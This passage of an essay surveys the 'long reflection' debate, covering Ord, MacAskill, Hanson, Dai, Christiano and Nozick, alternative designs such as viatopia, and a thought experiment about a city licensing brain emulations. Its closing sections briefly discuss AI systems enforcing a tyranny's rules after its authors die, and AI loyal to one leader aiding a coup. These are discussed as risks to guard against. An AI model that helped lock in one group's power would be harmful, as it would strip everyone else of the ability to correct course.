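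A pause may also help least in the worst cases. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, points out that if careful, open-minded people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. He worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people have any control.

### Does moral progress need material progress?

Some critics think a society that halted its material progress would also get worse at moral thinking. A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, and an army that believes its own propaganda loses battles, so competition gives people practice in facing facts. If little depended on being right, ideas could spread because they were enjoyable or because doubters were afraid to speak. In an economy that doesn't grow, one group can get richer only at another's expense, which gives people more reason to use moral arguments as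 weapons. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people tend to become more tolerant when living standards rise and less tolerant when they stagnate.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, raised a similar worry in reply to Christiano. He suggested that today's habits of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because people elsewhere feared conquest or wanted the same living standards. Without such pressure, he thought, these habits might drift as clothing fashions do. Dai guessed that humanity would lose well over half of its potential value because people failed to think properly. Christiano guessed about 20 per cent, and thought half of that loss would come from errors that the wisest people alive could avoid. He saw little evidence that societies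 backslide permanently. Dai replied that such evidence would be hard to find because nobody can see the far future, but that he already saw severe backsliding.

Competition mostly rewards people for being right about what helps them win. Chicken farmers learned a great deal about how birds grow but had no commercial reason to learn whether lame birds suffer. Britain gave up a slave trade that was probably still profitable, so some moral progress has come from people who acted against a commercial incentive. The criticism is therefore stronger against a period of reflection that stops growth altogether than against one that delays a few technologies.

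In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposed a different test of ideas, suggesting that fairly free migration would give some evidence of which societies are better to live in. But he also suggested that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous, in which case the most attractive country would have to turn people away.

### Dai's proposal and Ord's reply

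In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) proposed a "Long Self-Correction" as an alternative to the long reflection. He thinks the older name implies that people mainly need more time, but they have flaws that more thinking may not fix. In his view, people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realising it, much of their morality is a contest for status, and plausible arguments easily mislead them. He concludes that humans are not yet fit to build or oversee very powerful AI. He finds hope in the progress people have made, somewhat mysteriously, on such problems over a very long time. He would preserve the environment in which this progress happened and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

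In the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that he regarded the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He sees the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process, involving philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, that has brought dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years. He thinks people could do somewhat better than leaving this process alone, but he is cautious about formalising it because a formal structure could make it easier to get stuck. Ideally, he would allow thousands of years for the reflection.

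Ord also complained that Hanson was attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They wanted to delay radical steps, such as spreading through the galaxy or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). People could take each step once they had found that its risk was low or unavoidable, or had made a safer version.

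Dai and Ord still disagreed about what should come first. Dai doubted that humanity could be secure until it had largely corrected its flaws, because flawed people might settle on a wrong answer or stop too early out of overconfidence. Ord wanted to deal with the immediate dangers first. He expected later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

Ord's reply answers much of Hanson's objection. If people stay free to change how they work, trade and raise children, nobody has to police ordinary life. Hanson had also conceded that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But the charge that Hanson attacked a straw man is only partly fair. In the passage Hanson quoted from *The Precipice*, Ord says humanity should be confident about its broad aims before each action that could lock in much of the future. His examples include genetic improvement and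 the freedom to adopt new biological forms. Somebody would have to decide which other actions qualify, and enforce the delay everywhere.

Ord and Hanson also expect different things to happen during the delay. Ord would leave people free to make ordinary choices, whose effects would keep accumulating, and he trusts those choices because he thinks the past three thousand years went well. Hanson thinks norms decay in a rich, peaceful world with few cultures, and the long reflection could easily be such a world. In *Directed Culture Trials*, Hanson warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

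A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* gave a less flattering explanation of moral progress, arguing that rich people no longer need slaves because they can pay for services and use machines, and that public figures behave better because they are on camera. The commenter thinks the treatment of animals shows how shallow the improvement is. If that is right, people may need further technical progress to become more moral, and thousands of years of debate might achieve little without it.

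### Other designs that leave the destination open

Nozick based his framework for utopia on a thought experiment in which anyone can create any community, with any members they choose, but each member can then leave and create another. A community can't exploit its members for long, because they would leave. It lasts only if none of them can think of a better one that would also last. Real people can't create communities at will, so Nozick settled for a minimal state that protects their freedom to form and leave them. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members were free to leave. He admitted that real communities interfere with one another, and that somebody has to make sure children learn about the alternatives.

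Hanson would settle even less in advance. In *Prefer Law To Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he recommends relying on shared law. He expects it to protect humans even after robots become far more capable, if the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Robots that rely on property rights in their own dealings would presumably hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing humans. A reader replied that such a law must also stop anyone from centralising power, which may be possible only if many robots compete.

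People who want something specific to last could pay for it. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He considers this easier and safer than trying to prove that no future AI system will hold values its makers would dislike.

Christiano observes that people who are busy competing tend to adopt whatever beliefs help them win. Pausing all competition would be very hard, because it would mean halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. Christiano therefore wants people to be able to think at their own pace while trustworthy AI systems earn money and provide protection for them. Someone could then spend thirty years reading and talking without faster rivals coming to own everything.

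He has no clean solution to the problem of persuasion. People need to talk to each other to think well, but those conversations also let them manipulate each other. He also worries that someone will tell an AI system to enforce their present beliefs forever, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

MacAskill developed his approach further in Forethought's *Better Futures* essays of 2025. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, so events in the next few decades may settle much of how well things go. *Convergence and Compromise* starts from the claim that few likely futures achieve most of what is possible unless people work seriously towards the best ones. It still leaves room for a very good future, because people can aim for one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes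 are common because engineers aimed at flight.

MacAskill has since named his intermediate goal "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, lost hikers may not know where to go, but they know that higher ground will give them a better view. He lists likely features such as abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and debates that better arguments tend to win, and he treats the long reflection as one possible version. He rejects Popper's piecemeal approach to the arrival of superintelligence because he expects many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to decide which to deal with first.

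| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Safety from extinction, and a delay on radical steps | What people finally decide is valuable |
| Framework for utopia | Individual rights, including the right to leave | How each community lives |
| Shared law | Property, contracts and a way to settle disputes | What anyone wants |
| Decoupling | People's share of resources while they think | What they conclude |
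| Viatopia | Safety, abundance and the ability to change course | The final destination |

None of these designs is neutral between ways of life. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's view that if some values are going to be locked in anyway, people should try to make those values open-minded and exploratory. The reviewer complains that MacAskill gives too little weight to conscience. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live may see a thousand years of moral exploration as error.

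### A city decides whether to permit ems

Suppose a company applies to a self-governing city for permission to sell ems (brain emulations) of a popular singer to her fans. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson complained about an episode of fiction with this plot because it showed ems in one small use while the rest of the world stayed familiar. If engineers can copy a singer, they can also copy a programmer, so the city would be deciding about the whole em economy.

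A city that believed in the long reflection would probably refuse to allow ems for now, since they are clearly a radical step. It would also have to persuade every other government to refuse, because a few places that allowed ems might soon outgrow the rest. In the meantime it could permit research on brain diseases, though that research might make brain scanning easier.

Under Nozick's framework, the city could approve the application and its neighbours could forbid ems, so residents who disliked the result could move. The ems would need the same freedom. But an em can leave only if someone elsewhere has the hardware and is willing to run her, and a spur who exists for an afternoon has no time to find someone who will. Moving away would not protect humans from competition with ems, because a neighbour who gets rich through lawful trade violates nobody's rights.

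If the city relied on a shared law, it would let ems own property, make contracts and go to court, and its human residents could live on their investments. It would still have to decide whether ems could vote. If the city began with 1,000 ems and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber the humans within thirteen months. Hanson mentions in *Prefer Law To Values* that large numbers of immigrants might vote to overturn the law, or might revolt if they were unhappy. Ems could do the former if the city let them vote, but denying them the vote might make them unhappy enough to revolt.

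Ems fit badly into Christiano's scheme. It works because AI systems compete on behalf of people who stay out of the competition, but an em who works for a living has to compete itself, with its own values at stake. Employers would choose which ems to copy, and so decide which values became common. The city could avoid this by giving competitive work only to AI systems that are not copies of people, but it might then lose business to cities where ems work.

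MacAskill would see several warning signs in ems. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists changes that could have extremely lasting effects, and ems could bring three of them: the first immortal beings, the widespread design of new beings, and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways. For decisions that people don't yet know how to make well, he recommends laws that expire unless renewed. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he gives the example of Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary.

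If ems think a thousand times faster than humans, a temporary twenty-year licence for ems would feel to them like 20,000 years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, but a limit that gave the ems twenty years of experience would be reached in about a week of the city's time.

The city would also have to decide what to do with existing ems when the licence ended. It could not switch them off without killing people, or something very like people. So a trial would be reversible only if the city strictly limited the number of ems and set aside money to keep them running after production stopped. The city would therefore have to forbid the thousands of copies that the company selling the singer would want to make.

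### Who would enforce the conditions?

Whichever design the city chose, it would need other places to respect the same rules. Somebody would have to stop a country that ignores a ban on ems, conquers its neighbours or refuses to let people leave. Anyone strong enough to do this everywhere could also abuse that power.

Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from invading each other, but said he had nothing special to add to what others had written about controlling it. In the passage Hanson quotes, Ord warns that running the world like one big country could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by making bad values permanent. He would prefer the bare minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from ruining everyone's future.

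Central power may also arise without anyone planning it. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill points out that whichever company or country builds superintelligence first will have to decide whose orders the AI follows. If AI systems soon did almost all the work in the economy, the board of the project that built the superintelligence could become something like a world government. People who refuse to plan for central power may therefore get it anyway, under whatever rules the project happened to have.

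Countries can sometimes avoid a race without a central authority. MacAskill thinks the United States could promise to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keep that promise, and China could then do the same. Each could watch the other and respond to cheating. This works when cheating is slow and visible, as it is with building power stations, but less well for software, which a company can improve in secret.

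The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has the same weakness. Only nine countries have such weapons today, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world has lived with that breach, but a country that used ems to grow a thousandfold in a year might be too strong for anyone to oppose by the time other governments agreed on a response.

Suppose that each century without a central authority brings a 10 per cent chance that a race ends in irreversible disaster. An authority reduces this to 2 per cent, but has a 3 per cent chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny. Humanity then has about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding both disasters for a thousand years with the authority, and about 35 per cent without it. If the chance of tyranny is 9 per cent a century instead of 3, humanity's chances are slightly better without the authority. Over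 ten thousand years, the chance of avoiding both disasters is below 1 per cent in every case.

Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why a very long reflection under a strong authority is hard to defend. The authority might get people through a dangerous period, but if it can't make the dangers far smaller in that time, either a race or the authority will probably ruin the future later. Tyranny may also be a greater danger than it was in the past, when tyrants died and had rivals abroad who could shelter their critics or defeat them. A world authority would have no such rivals, and AI systems could keep enforcing its rules after everyone who wrote them was dead.

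This favours central control only where one breach could cause a change nobody can undo, and where countries could not detect the breach and respond in time. For ems, inspectors might control brain scanners and the largest computing sites while leaving local governments to decide how people live. The control should also lapse unless people vote to continue it. Hanson feared that a small group could block any proposal to end the long reflection, but if the reflection ended by default, a small group might instead be able to block its renewal.

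Expiry dates have a mixed record. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency in 1981 and kept renewing it until 2012. The Roman republic, by contrast, could appoint a dictator for up to six months in a crisis, and for about three centuries dictators generally gave up their power on time. Then Sulla and Julius Caesar took the office with armies loyal to them personally, and Caesar had himself made dictator for life. MacAskill similarly fears AI systems that are loyal to one leader. He wants militaries to buy AI from several suppliers, several branches of government to oversee it, and the systems to refuse to help with a coup.
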